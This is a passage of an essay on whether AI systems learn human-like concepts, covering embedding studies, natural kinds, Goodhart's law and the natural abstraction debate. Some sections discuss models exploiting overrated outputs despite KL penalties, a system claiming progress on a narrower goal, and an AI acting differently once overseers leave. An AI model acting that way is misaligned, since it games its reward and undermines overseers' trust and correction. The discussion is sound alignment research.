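Odd-one-out scores combine two aspects of a concept, where its boundaries lie and which members are typical. An orange, for example, is a more typical fruit than a squash. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) studied the two aspects separately in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They used classic experiments from the 1970s in which people had judged 1,049 items in 34 categories. They then used an algorithm to group the same words based on embeddings from more than 40 language models.

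The models' groups matched the human categories fairly well, scoring about 0.55 at the models' best layers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed list of numbers, scored nearly as well as the modern models. The basic categories are apparently easy to learn from which words occur near each other.

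But most models' embeddings had a correlation of less than 0.2 with people's ratings of how typical each item was. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress concepts more aggressively than people do and lose nuance. That may be so, but their main typicality comparison used embeddings from the models' input layer, where a word has no context. The models might represent typicality in later layers. The study also couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because its method needs access to the embeddings.

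Together, the two results suggest that a model can classify both robins and penguins as birds without treating the robin as the better example. This difference from people matters little for sorting familiar words. It matters more for extending a concept to a new case, because people often do that by comparing the case with typical members.

### Same behaviour, different internals

Evidence against a strong version of convergence predates the Platonic hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions* describes the record as mixed. Li and colleagues began the study of "convergent learning" in 2015 and found that networks shared many features, but that several appeared in only one network. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks to combine two operations from group theory, such as two rotations of a shape, into one. The networks learned different representations, and in different orders,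 even when they had the same architecture and saw the same data in the same sequence.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a more recent and more general hypothesis, called *fractured entangled representation*. Under this hypothesis, ordinary training tends to break what should be one piece of knowledge into several disconnected pieces, and to tangle those pieces with others that should be independent. For example, a network might have one mechanism for counting apples and another for counting sheep, with the second affected by the colour of the field. Its answers could be as good as those of a network with a single concept of number.

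The hypothesis challenges the common belief that representations improve as networks grow. It also suggests a reason to distrust similarity scores as evidence of shared concepts. These scores measure how a network arranges the test items, and a network with fractured representations could still arrange familiar items normally. The difference might appear only when someone asks it to count something new.

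### Is the world responsible, or the data?

Today's systems learn from photographs, text and code that people made. Two networks may therefore form the same concepts because both have learned the structure of the world, or because both have learned the same human view of it.

Shared data can produce agreement in several ways, most directly when two training sets contain many of the same items, as large collections from the internet do. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data should lead to broad agreement about categories.

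Human selection would affect the results even if the training data didn't overlap. People mostly photograph whole objects from about eye level, in good light, with the subject in the middle. They rarely photograph a patch of wall, or half of one chair together with half of another. A network trained on a billion such pictures is learning from scenes that people have already divided into objects. The test materials have the same bias. A caption names what its writer considered the subject of the picture, so comparing captions with pictures tests agreement on the divisions people already make.

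The networks also have much in common. Most are variants of a few architectures, and nearly all learn by gradually adjusting their weights. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, which could push AI systems towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Adding more data of the same kind wouldn't remove the problem. Satellite images and medical scans would broaden the collection, but people chose what those instruments detect, at what resolution, and which results to keep. Learners that interact with the world at other scales might need other concepts. Koepke and colleagues make a similar point using the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's argument that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. A tick's consists of gradients of warmth and a bat's of echoes, and the two might hardly overlap.

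Physics lends some support to this worry, because physicists use different theories at different scales and the connections between them aren't always smooth. Describing a gas by its temperature and pressure requires deciding which differences between its molecules to ignore. Wentworth would reply that chaos in the gas determines which differences can be ignored, and he could add that the tick and the bat draw on the same stock of concepts. That reply defends the hypothesis, but it makes convergence much less useful to anyone hoping that a particular AI will have a particular human concept.

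### Replies to the shared-data objection

Human photographs alone probably don't explain the agreement, because language models that have only read about colours arrange colour words roughly as people perceive the colours. Abdou and colleagues found this, and Huh and colleagues reproduced it. Huh and colleagues also derived roughly the same arrangement without any words, from how often colours occur near one another in photographs.

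This is harder to explain by overlapping data, since pixels and sentences share no items. But both kinds of data reflect human vision. The people who wrote the sentences saw the world through human eyes, and ordinary cameras record red, green and blue because that suits human vision. A bee, which sees ultraviolet, might group flowers differently.

Some information also carries over badly, or not at all, from one medium to another. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, using a reviewer's example. It is easy to write "I believe in the freedom of speech", but hard to see how a picture could convey it. They expect two networks to form similar representations only to the extent that their inputs carry the same information. Value-relevant concepts may well fall outside what pictures and text share, so even if image and text networks represented cars and dogs identically, that wouldn't show much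 about whether they share a concept of liberty.

Animals offer better evidence because their brains weren't trained on internet data. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges at a particular angle, according to a review by Jan Kirchner quoted in *Natural Abstractions*. Similar edge detectors appear in the early layers of artificial vision networks. The structure of natural scenes explains this similarity better than people's selection of photographs does.

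Networks that recognise objects well also tend to resemble the visual system in ways other than edge detection, and Huh and colleagues cite several studies of this. But they cite another in which a network's match to the brain depended heavily on its training data, which brings back the original worry. Brains also differ among mammals, only some of which arrange their edge-detecting neurons in a pinwheel pattern around a central point. Edges are an unusually easy case, since detecting them is close to the best way for any system to summarise a small patch of an image. There is no similar reason to think that the concept of a chair is the best solution to a problem.

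The two explanations can also both be true. People have a word for dogs, and photograph them, partly because dogs form a real cluster, with many properties that occur together. Human data would then pass on existing structure. People couldn't have photographed a regularity that didn't exist, but they could easily have overlooked real ones.

The cause of the agreement may not matter much in practice as long as AI systems go on learning from human material. Someone who wants a system to recognise a dog only needs it to have the concept. The cause becomes important if the system starts to learn mainly from its own experiments or from instruments that people can't read, because agreement that came from human data could then fade. Telling the explanations apart requires learners whose data people haven't selected, which a later section discusses.

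The evidence supports moderate convergence for ordinary objects. Networks that learn from human data form broadly the same categories as one another and as people, and text models also share a good deal of finer structure. Agreement between image models and text models is much coarser, and models' embeddings only weakly reflect people's sense of which examples of a category are typical.

None of these comparisons tests whether concepts stay stable in new situations. Researchers chose familiar photographs, passages and nouns, in which the usual features of each object occur together, and checked whether two systems arranged them similarly. A test of stability would need examples in which those features occur separately.

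## Which clusters of features survive a change of circumstances

When a concept's features start to occur separately, whether the concept survives depends on why they used to occur together. On Armstrong's account, a concept breaks when its features stop being correlated. If Wentworth is right, some features are correlated because they have a common cause. As long as that cause still operates in the new circumstances, most of the features should still appear together, and a learner can treat one that doesn't match the rest as an error. If the features coincided only by chance, or because of how someone chose the examples, there is no reason to expect them to keep appearing together.

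### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose a learner has to recognise an illness from four signs: fever, rash, cough and swollen glands. The teacher shows it only clear cases, labelling patients with all four signs "ill" and patients with none "well".

In world A, half the patients have an infection that produces the signs. Each sign is right 95% of the time, which means that it is present in a patient with the infection and absent in a patient without it, and the errors are independent. In world B there is no infection, and each sign is an independent coin flip. The training set looks the same in both worlds because the teacher discarded every patient with a mixture of signs. (The teacher could have told the worlds apart by counting the discarded patients, who make up about 19% of the total in A and 87.5% in B.)

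The worlds look very different once the learner sees patients whom nobody has selected.

| Among new patients | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| All four signs agree | 81.5% | 12.5% |
| One sign differs from the other three | 17.2% | 50% |
| Two signs are present and two absent | 1.4% | 37.5% |
| "Has a fever" and "has a rash" give different verdicts | 9.5% | 50% |
| The fourth sign is present when the other three are | 95% | 50% |

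The learner doesn't need labels to work out any of these figures. Among 20 new patients, it should find about 16 whose signs all agree if it is in A, and two or three if it is in B.

The learner should also treat disagreement between the signs differently in the two worlds. In A, at least three of the four signs are right for 98.6% of patients, so counting signs works better than relying on any one of them. Most of the remaining patients are ties, and a majority of the signs is wrong for only about one patient in 2,000. In B, there is no underlying illness for the signs to indicate. "Ill" only meant "has all four signs", so when the signs disagree, someone has to decide which of them matter. A method like DivDis, which trains two classifiers to give independent answers, suits B, but in A it would separate two rules that the learner should combine.

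### From a range of rules to one concept

Armstrong's refactorings of the factory reward form a continuous range, because any four weights that add up to 1 work. *Natural Abstractions* claims that shared concepts are roughly discrete, which implies that most learners don't end up scattered over such a range. A common cause can explain why they don't scatter.

Suppose a rule gives each of the four signs a weight and calls a patient ill if the signs that are present have more than half the total weight. Infinitely many such rules give every sign a positive weight that is less than half the total. Any three signs then outweigh the fourth, so the rules all give the same verdict when at least three signs are present or at least three are absent. They can differ only about patients with two signs present and two absent. Those patients make up 1.4% of A and 37.5% of B, so the rules come very close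 to a single concept in A but not in B.

Other rules, including "has a fever" and formulas that subtract a point for one of the features, fall outside this group but fit the training labels just as well. In A, the unlabelled patients are evidence against these rules, because the rules predict the remaining signs less well than a simple count does.

The infection in A is close to a natural latent. It accounts for all the agreement between the signs, and any three signs are nearly always enough to detect it. It is also either present or absent. If it came in degrees, the signs would still indicate a single scale, but the example would not determine how severe a case must be to count as "ill".

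### Clusters with a mechanism behind them

Philosophers have long argued about whether categories like these are *natural kinds*, which correspond to real divisions in the world, or groupings made by the people who use them. Richard Boyd proposed in the late 1980s that many natural kinds are *homeostatic property clusters*. Some mechanism tends to produce a cluster's properties together, so members of the kind share many of them, though there may be no property that every member must have. Boyd wanted a middle way between essentialism, which requires a fixed set of defining properties, and conventionalism, which lets people group things however they like.

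*Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (de Canson, 2026) gives the example of horses, which have four legs, three gaits and a complex social life, though a horse that loses a leg is still a horse. The properties occur together because horses descend from other horses and inherit them.

De Canson's main example is multiple sclerosis. Immune cells attack myelin, the sheath around nerve fibres, and leave patches of damage that disrupt nerve signals. Damage to the optic nerve, for example, causes loss of vision. The same process explains why brain scans show lesions, why many patients benefit from drugs that suppress the immune system, and why the disease tends to get worse. Symptoms vary considerably between patients, much as they do in world A.

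Boyd's own definition included clusters whose properties support one another, as well as those with a common cause. Shops bring people to a town centre, and those people attract more shops. Correlations alone may not distinguish the two kinds of cluster, but changing one feature can. If the features support one another, losing one can lead to the loss of others. Closing half the shops would drive away some of the people, whereas a cream that hides the rash leaves the infection and the fever as they were.

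Natural kinds differ slightly from natural abstractions. *Natural Abstractions* points out that philosophers dispute whether human-made things like cars can be natural kinds, but that under Wentworth's hypothesis cars, like trees, would probably be natural abstractions.

### Who decides what counts as one mechanism?

The standard objection to Boyd is that defining kinds by mechanisms only moves the problem, because we then need to know where one mechanism ends and another begins, and when two mechanisms are of the same type. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, Craver (2009) argued that the answers to both questions depend partly on human convention.

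Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, divide this objection into three problems. The first is which of the many things that influence a disease are parts of its mechanism. The second is how detailed the description should be. The third is that causes and clusters don't always match one to one. In late-stage syphilis, for example, the same original cause can set off different bodily processes, which produce different clusters of symptoms. Syphilis might then count as one disease for prevention but as several for treating the damage.

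Whether multiple sclerosis counts as one disease or two depends on how finely its mechanism is described, because its two forms share a broad mechanism but differ in the details. In the relapsing-remitting form, the body repairs some of the damaged myelin, and symptoms partly recede between attacks. In the primary-progressive form, neither the repair nor the recovery happens. De Canson accepts that the choice of grouping depends on what people want to know, and she thinks medicine is right to use both. But she argues that multiple sclerosis and heart disease can't be grouped as a single disease, whatever people want to know, because no mechanism underlies those two and nothing else.

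This reply works well for medicine, where doctors can switch between the groupings as needed, but it is less reassuring for goals. A system told to reduce multiple sclerosis could report excellent progress after treating only the relapsing form, and whether it had done as asked would depend on which grouping the person who gave the instruction had in mind. A common mechanism replaces Armstrong's continuous range with a short list of nested options, but someone may still have to choose among them.

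The philosopher Matthew Slater raises a separate objection, that many clusters in science have no such mechanism. The properties of a chemical element occur together because of the number of protons in its nucleus, which isn't a process. He therefore defines natural kinds by the stability of the cluster, without reference to causes. Onishi and Serpico reply that stability alone can't account for some of the predictions scientists make about natural kinds. Their reply matters particularly when circumstances change. A learner with only a record of stability knows that the features have stayed together so far. If it also knows the cause, it can work out what would separate them.

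### Stable mechanisms and unstable correlations

Statisticians who study causes similarly distinguish causal mechanisms from correlations. A causal mechanism determines how probable an effect is, given its causes. The mechanism may stay the same in places where the causes are more or less common, even though many correlations change.

Suppose the infection in world A becomes rare, so that one patient in 100 has it instead of one in two. It still produces each sign as before. But the correlation between any two signs falls from 0.81 to 0.14, because each sign now appears mostly in uninfected patients. A patient with a fever used to have a 95% chance of being infected and now has a 16% chance. A patient with all four signs still has a 99.9% chance.

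A concept can survive a change in correlations, which qualifies Armstrong's claim that concepts break when correlations do. A learner that monitored only the correlations would conclude that "ill" had splintered when the illness had only become less common. It has to model the infection separately from the signs to notice that the concept is intact.

One way to find stable mechanisms is to compare several environments. Suppose that in one hospital 90% of infected patients and 10% of other patients arrive by ambulance, while in a second hospital the figures are 60% and 40%. The figures for fever are the same in both. A learner that compares the hospitals has a reason to rely less on ambulance arrival as a sign of infection, although in the first hospital it was nearly as good a sign as fever. Machine learning researchers have used this idea to build training methods that look for features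 whose relationship to the label stays the same across environments.

Such a comparison rules out only the coincidences that break in at least one of the environments. For example, comparing groups of CoinRun's training levels would not have revealed the coincidence, because the coin was in the same place in all of them. A relationship can also hold in every hospital studied so far and fail in the next one, for example if its patients have had a vaccine that prevents the fever but not the cough.

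### Pushing one feature to an extreme

A system with a goal adds another difficulty, because it searches for the cases with the highest score instead of taking cases as they come. The economist Charles Goodhart warned about this in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave *Goodhart's law* its usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Suppose a feature and the thing we care about are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.9, and we measure each in standard deviations from its average. A case that scores 2 on the feature has an expected score of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on the thing we care about, a shortfall of 0.2. A case that scores 6 has an expected score of 5.4, a shortfall of 0.6. The shortfall grows, but it is always a tenth of the feature score, so choosing cases with higher feature scores still gets us more of what we care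 about, on average.

The feature becomes a worse guide to which of the top cases is best. The correlation is 0.9 over all cases, about 0.54 among the top 1% and about 0.36 among the top millionth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that with normally distributed errors this correlation eventually goes to zero, but extremely slowly. They consider this a very weak form of Goodhart's law.

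The results can be much worse if the errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. An extreme score can come from an extreme case or an extreme error, and whichever is more common accounts for most of the top scores.

Suppose now that the feature measures the thing we care about perfectly, except that one case in a thousand gets a score that is 6 too high. The correlation is 0.98, higher than before. A case that scores 2 has an expected true value of almost exactly 2. But only about one case in a billion has a true value as high as 6, so a case that scores 6 is almost certainly an average case with an error. Its expected true value is about zero, and the shortfall is 6 instead of 0.6. Above a score of about 4.2, most scores are errors. Someone who checked the feature on a few hundred ordinary cases would probably find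 it close to perfect.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when the errors follow a *power law*, a common kind of heavy tail. With a correlation of 0.9, choosing fewer than about the top half can be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. They also suggest that systems that change their surroundings, such as video recommenders with billions of users, may create heavy tails through feedback. Tests on a fixed dataset would not detect this. Such feedback is a statistical version of Armstrong's worry that a powerful system breaks correlations by its own actions.

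### Errors that depend on the goal

The damage is limited when the errors are independent of the thing we care about. A higher true value then always makes a case more likely to pass any threshold, so the cases that pass can't be worse, on average, than the full set. Too much selection loses the gains from moderate selection, but it does no worse than choosing at random.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. Let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. If both are normally distributed, the goal has a larger variance than the error, and we keep only cases whose measured score is above a high threshold *m*, then the expected value of the goal is approximately

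(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the goal reaches 80% of the threshold if errors are independent. This falls to 71% if c = 0.25, so that better cases also tend to have more inflated scores. It rises to 100% if c = −0.25, because errors then tend to lower the scores of better cases, which have to make up for this to reach the threshold. For all three values of c, the goal keeps increasing with the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this *benign*, even though the correlation among the selected cases still goes to zero.

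In their other example, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. The goal can't go below zero, and its average is 1. As the threshold rises, the expected value of the goal falls towards zero, so selection gives much worse results than choosing at random. In one version, the expected value is about 0.01 at a threshold of 10. With a somewhat lighter tail, it falls faster, to about 0.001 at the same threshold, because they constructed the example so that a large error then implies an even lower value of the goal. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing which cases tend to have large errors, as well as the shape of the tail.

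A common safeguard is to penalise a system for departing from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines why this can fail for language models trained on human ratings. Suppose the original model gives a certain output once in a trillion attempts, and the rating system overrates it by ten million points. A new model that gives this output once in a million attempts raises its average rating by 10. The penalty is only about 0.00001 nats, and the model is no more useful than before. Whether training finds such a strategy depends on the details of the process. The paper also reports that ratings with a light tail or an upper limit prevent this failure.

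### How a natural cluster can still fail

Even features that cluster because of a real common cause can stop occurring together when circumstances change, most obviously when the cause disappears. Suppose a treatment permanently stopped the immune attack in multiple sclerosis. Patients would still have the old lesions and perhaps the vision loss, but drugs that suppress the immune system would no longer help them, and damage from the attacks would stop building up. The mechanism that produced the remaining features would no longer connect them, and whether these patients "have" the disease would become a matter of definition. In the example of the four signs, removing the infection and leaving the signs to chance would turn world A into world B.

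Suppose also that the infection in A is really two infections that had always occurred together, one causing the fever and rash and the other the cough and swollen glands. If they begin to spread independently, about 41% of patients will have both signs from one pair and neither from the other. That pattern occurs in 0.5% of patients when there is one infection and in 12.5% when the signs are coin flips, so a learner could again detect the change from unlabelled data. It would then have two natural concepts, each as sound as the original. But it could not learn from any amount of patient data which of the two infections people had meant by "ill", because nobody had needed to distinguish them before.

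In the last kind of failure, the cause is still in place, but a system pushes one feature far beyond its usual range. For example, holding a thermometer over a match gives a high reading without a fever. Using several features helps, and Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures of the same goal, but the method of combining them matters a great deal. If the learner averages the four signs, an extreme enough temperature can outweigh the other three, whereas if each sign gets one vote, that temperature counts for only one vote in four. Voting therefore protects the concept from a system that can manipulate one sign, but a system that can manipulate three will still make the learner classify a healthy person as infected.

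## Do the concepts behind human values have the required structure?

In world A, a patient with three of the four signs is almost certainly ill, because a single infection produces all four. The concepts of happiness, justice and honour would be equally reliable if the features of each also had a single cause. Such a cause is easy to find for trees, which people also care about, but harder to find for justice and harder still for human values as a whole.

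### What people value and how they value it

Wentworth separates human values from their inputs, which are the things people care about. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he gave his trousers, windows and trees as examples of inputs, and said that he doesn't care much about fluctuations in quantum fields. He describes a person's values as a function that takes these inputs and ranks possible outcomes. He said the inputs are variables in the person's model of the world, since people had values long before anyone's model included quantum fields.

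Wentworth is much more confident that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions than that human values themselves are. An essay on his hypothesis had credited him with a probability of about 70% that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values. He replied that the 70% was his probability that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true *and* that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions. He then raised the figure to at least 85%, apparently for the same pair of claims, which would mean that each claim has a probability of at least 85%. He gave no figure for whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction.

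In his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*, he estimated a chance of only about 10% that AI would turn out aligned if researchers simply carried on with deep learning. This doesn't contradict the 70%, because a system can know what people care about without pursuing it.

The distinction matters because two people can share every input and still want different things. Suppose they agree on what liberty and safety are, and on how much of each two possible societies have. They give the first society 9 for liberty and 3 for safety, and the second 4 and 8. Someone who gives liberty a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 prefers the first society, by 7.2 to 5.2. Someone with the reverse weights prefers the second, by 6.8 to 4.8.

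The weights also form a continuous range, like the blends of a gear's speed and temperature, so the two inputs don't single out one pair of weights as right. If everyone used the same weights, a learner could still discover them by studying almost anyone. But values differ widely between distant cultures, and Wentworth called this the main kind of argument that makes him think human values are *not* a natural abstraction.

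Asking people doesn't reliably reveal the function either. On AXRP, Wentworth described people who say their favourite food is kale salad, and suspected they were thinking about how the answer sounded rather than whether they enjoyed the salad. Armstrong doubts that the full function exists. He said on AXRP that most people have never settled how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, so for them the question has several possible answers. This doesn't worry him much, because hardly any of those answers lead to a world without art or a world without people.

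### Honour, gender and happiness

Armstrong thinks that even some of the inputs lack the required structure. His evidence is that honour has already splintered, gender is splintering now, and happiness will probably splinter too.

Honour once covered a man's courage, his reputation, his rank and whether he kept his word. Someone who wants to increase honour today has to say which of these they mean. An employee who exposes a fraud, for example, may show courage and honesty but lose both reputation and position. These features plausibly went together in the past because they supported one another. Where a man's credit and marriage prospects depended on his good name, he could lose his reputation and rank by breaking a promise. Contracts and courts later took over much of the enforcement of promises, and the features no longer reliably occurred together.

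The concept of gender combines bodily characteristics, legal status, social role and a person's own sense of who they are. These coincide for most people, but people now disagree about which should determine a person's gender when they don't. The disagreement has practical consequences because lawmakers and institutions that use the word have to choose one.

Defenders of natural abstractions can answer that words and concepts are different things. A commenter on *Wittgenstein's Language Games*, an essay about the hypothesis, argues that words don't map stably one-to-one onto concepts, so what people attach words to is only a rough guide to which abstractions are natural. On this view, "honour" was one word for several concepts, and courage and promise-keeping might each be natural. Wentworth said on AXRP that social pressure keeps some words attached to bad abstractions, especially in politics.

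He proposed a sign that a word has no natural abstraction behind it: people who use the word keep confusing one another, because no two of them have quite the same concept. The test is sensible, but in 1750 "honour" would probably have passed as natural. People confused one another about the word only after its features had separated, and by then any goal that used it had already failed. Even if each part of honour is natural, that doesn't help someone told to maximise "honour".

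Armstrong's claim about happiness is a forecast, so it is the weakest evidence of the three. He can point to people with amnesia and programs that print "I am happy", but ordinary speakers still use the word without much trouble.

### Human rights and legal equality

Moral concepts can also extend well to new situations. Armstrong gave two examples of this on the AXRP podcast besides the path to votes for women, although he denies that human value has a "true essence".

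One is human rights. He thinks the idea spread to new places and situations fairly easily because the division between what is human and what isn't is relatively clear. People fight hardest over the cases where it is unclear, such as embryos and fetuses. The division is also partly an accident. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, we would live alongside a second intelligent species that might not value some of what we value, and human rights would be a much more complicated idea.

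Boundaries like this follow a gap in the population, as ACE's boundaries did for photographs of faces. Armstrong suggests either drawing the boundary generously enough to include creatures that would fill the gap, or not creating them. In his 2020 account, he pointed out that nobody has to work out how to treat a race of willing slaves if nobody builds one. But companies that build digital minds could fill the gap quickly, and a decision not to create such minds would have to bind every company.

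Armstrong's other example is legal equality. People have innate feelings about fairness, but these depend so much on the situation that a storyteller can make almost any behaviour seem fair or unfair. Legal equality is one fairly simple rule drawn from these feelings. It leaves out a great deal, including many inequalities, which it permits. Armstrong regards this as a successful extrapolation, but he doubts that people starting again from the same feelings would arrive at the same rule. He thinks they might organise society around a different kind of equality.

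This counts against the view that people discovered legal equality in the way they arguably discovered energy. If Armstrong is right, the concept is now fairly stable, but people starting over might not arrive at it again.

### Justice and instinct

A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post explained why the concepts behind human values might differ from the concept of a tree. Someone can recover the human concept of a tree by studying trees, because it depends mostly on them, but the concept of justice may depend much more on the people who have it. Game theory might supply some natural concepts close to justice, since any group that cooperates has to deal with cheats. But the commenter expected human ideas of justice to depend also on complicated innate social instincts, produced by a long evolutionary history that could easily have gone differently.

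The same commenter suggested a solution, and Wentworth agreed emphatically. If enough influential agents use an otherwise unnatural concept, it becomes useful for predicting distant events and therefore natural. For example, grouping together the animals that Jewish law permits people to eat helps a learner predict what a kosher butcher will sell, even though a learner that studied only animals' bodies would have no reason to group them that way.

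Wentworth pointed out that this can also happen without agents. If only one tree were left in the universe, most of its genetic sequence would carry no information about anything far away. In a forest of related trees, the shared sequence is a natural latent, and anyone can estimate it from a moderate sample. So something with a complicated origin can still be a natural latent if there are many copies of it. Human instincts are complicated, but billions of people have much the same ones.

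People also knew that related trees had something in common long before anyone could sequence DNA. Similarly, a learner could work out that human judgements of justice have a shared source without being able to write that source down. Wentworth adds that when people first saw wood under a microscope and found cells, they learned more about trees without deciding that they had been wrong about what trees were.

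This argument is a good answer to the claim that justice is too arbitrary for an AI to learn. It gives less reason to expect the concept to stay stable in new situations. The concept is natural only because people act on it, so it is less useful for prediction where people have less influence. The concept an AI learns this way may also have the wrong content. If what judges eat for lunch affects their verdicts, a system that predicts verdicts needs to model it, but people who ask for justice would want it left out.

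The commenter also argued that a summary that has to leave things out, unlike a lossless one, depends on what its user cares about. If the full pattern of human instincts is too large for any learner to store, different learners may keep different parts of it. The commenter guessed that values might make the most difference here. Wentworth replied that one can refer to an abstraction and learn about it without computing it in full, as people did with the trees' DNA. That answers the worry about reference, but two learners with different approximations could still give different verdicts.

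### Concepts and their observers

Martín Soto, another alignment researcher, questioned whether even pressure is natural in itself. He suggested to Wentworth that the concept is useful only to people who care about large-scale patterns in a gas, and would be useless to someone who cared about the position of one particular particle.

Wentworth replied that pressure, temperature and volume would still be the right summary, because chaos prevents anyone with ordinary instruments from predicting the particle's later position any better than those three quantities allow. Soto objected that someone who knows the pressure still knows almost nothing about where the particle is. Wentworth answered that observers can't choose which large-scale variables to track, because their observations limit what they can distinguish. They can only choose to discard more information. Someone who wants to predict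 a very fine detail of the particle's position might as well discard all of it, since no available summary would help.

Both then accepted that natural abstractions depend on what an observer can perceive, and possibly on what it wants to predict. *Abstractions are not Natural* takes this further, with the example of a system that has no concept of blue because its sensors can't detect the colour. It suggests that for almost any concept, one could probably build an observer with different senses that would fail to form it.

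Wentworth responds that intelligent systems aren't limited to their original senses. People can't see infrared light, for example, but they have built thermal cameras. He also compares some goals to a board game in which the players learn only near the end what counts as winning. Until then, a player does best to gather resources and information that would be useful under many possible winning conditions. Systems with such goals should learn a wide range of natural abstractions and pick up others as they need them. He expects this of humans and of any AI powerful enough to be dangerous, and agreed with Soto that such systems would end up tracking similar things. Soto found this reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments.

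A commenter on their conversation thought the gas example made the problem look too easy, because nearly every goal leads to the same three variables. More realistic situations may have a huge number of equally valid abstractions at different levels of detail, and each learner picks up the few that serve its purposes. Learning another one later can be hard, because it may depend on layers of simpler concepts that the learner never needed.

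The objection is strongest for concepts such as pain and happiness. People know these partly from their own experience, while an AI may have to infer them from words, behaviour and brain scans. Both kinds of evidence lead to the same conclusions about ordinary people. But the outside evidence about the one-minute programs consists mostly of their own reports, and there is no equivalent of a thermal camera to check whether the programs feel anything.

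### Too many candidates

Charlie Steiner, who also writes on alignment, raised nearly the opposite worry, that there are too many natural abstractions. A system that models people well might have one concept for what they say they want, another for what they actually choose, and a third for what they would want after long reflection. Each could be useful for prediction and easy to find in the system. Designers who asked the system to pursue "human values" might get any of them.

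*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, a short reply that its author calls "unconfident", argues that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural if more of the efficient ways of learning about the world favour it, and if it is easier to locate in what is learned. Its author guesses that the most natural candidate is a minimal model of what all acceptable versions of human values share.

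One commenter answered that this seemed to concede the point, since the values people would like a system to pursue are then not the natural abstraction. Another asked what the minimal model could be used for. The reply, offered without argument, was that it would be existentially safe to use as a goal.

Suppose we judge 100 possible policies by three versions of human values, and all three give the same verdict on 80 of them. A minimal model covers only those 80. That may be good enough for a system that can avoid the other 20. But the versions are likely to agree mainly on familiar policies, and a powerful system will mostly be choosing among unfamiliar ones.

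John Maxwell, another participant in these discussions, distinguished two hypotheses. Under the *unique* abstraction hypothesis, people and AI systems converge on a single definitive concept. Under the *useful* abstraction hypothesis, the set of good concepts is small enough that a search has a fair chance of including the human one. Steiner's worry is a serious problem for the unique hypothesis. The useful hypothesis can hold even if Steiner is right, but someone still has to pick from the set, as users of DivDis and ACE must.

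### Yudkowsky and the alien mind

Armstrong borrowed the rubes and bleggs from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in a 2022 list of dangers that an AI doesn't build its thoughts from human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and that this difference explains most of their other disagreements.

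Wentworth then worked out what would follow if Yudkowsky were right. In an extreme version, no faithful translation of human concepts into the AI's terms would fit inside the system. In a more realistic version, a translation exists but is very long, so designers would need great precision to install it. Either way, a system with the goal of keeping "humans" around would be using its own concept of humans, and might replace people with something that took fewer resources and fitted that concept just as well. Wentworth said he would find a 99% probability of doom reasonable in that case. He gave Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10–20%, which is roughly consistent with the 85% he gave his own.

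A commenter couldn't see how such a system was possible, reasoning that an AI that talks to people must be able to understand human concepts. Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, described an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its model would contain people in the sense that it would contain their atoms. To answer an exam question, it could calculate which marks on the paper would lead the examiner, treated as a physical system, to award a high score, without needing to think about what the question meant.

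The commenter asked why this mattered if the system behaved as well as one that understood. The commenter argued that someone could tell it to improve a company in ways that people would accept after long deliberation, and it could predict what they would accept. Wentworth answered that the system would represent that goal using its own concepts, so "company" and "accept" might mean something quite different to it in unfamiliar conditions.

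Another participant explained that the difference would appear once the overseer left. While a real overseer is present, the system can predict that person's reactions. Afterwards, "would a human accept this?" refers to nobody in particular, and the answer depends on whatever the system had been tracking all along. That might have been a philosopher's beliefs, or equally the sound waves in a certain part of the philosopher's study. Both would have fitted the training data perfectly, but the sound waves no longer express a moral philosophy after the philosopher leaves.

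A critic with a background in machine learning replied that engineers test for this kind of failure by holding back some of the data. The critic argued that if a system did worse on material produced after its training, its makers would lose money and want to fix it. The critic also thought that someone could always be present. The defender answered that the failure happens when no human is there to check, and experimenters can't reproduce their own absence in a test.

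The quantum-field system is an extreme case. Even its defender called the calculation intractable, and limited computing power is one of the main reasons to expect learners to use summaries. But a more ordinary system could fail in the same way, as the CoinRun agent did when the coin moved.

Yudkowsky's reply under the essay was milder than both his 2022 line and Wentworth's reconstruction. He expected an AI's concepts to have "some noticeable alignments" with human ones for the purely predictive parts of the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons. He expected less agreement about what one can do with things, and least about *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. In his example, an AI that has no experience of effort may have no concept of "easy to understand", or may have seven categories for what different methods can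 achieve. He considers human values heavily reflective. He also guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether machine learning can reliably give a system any intended goal, even when a good translation exists. Wentworth doubted this guess, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do so either.

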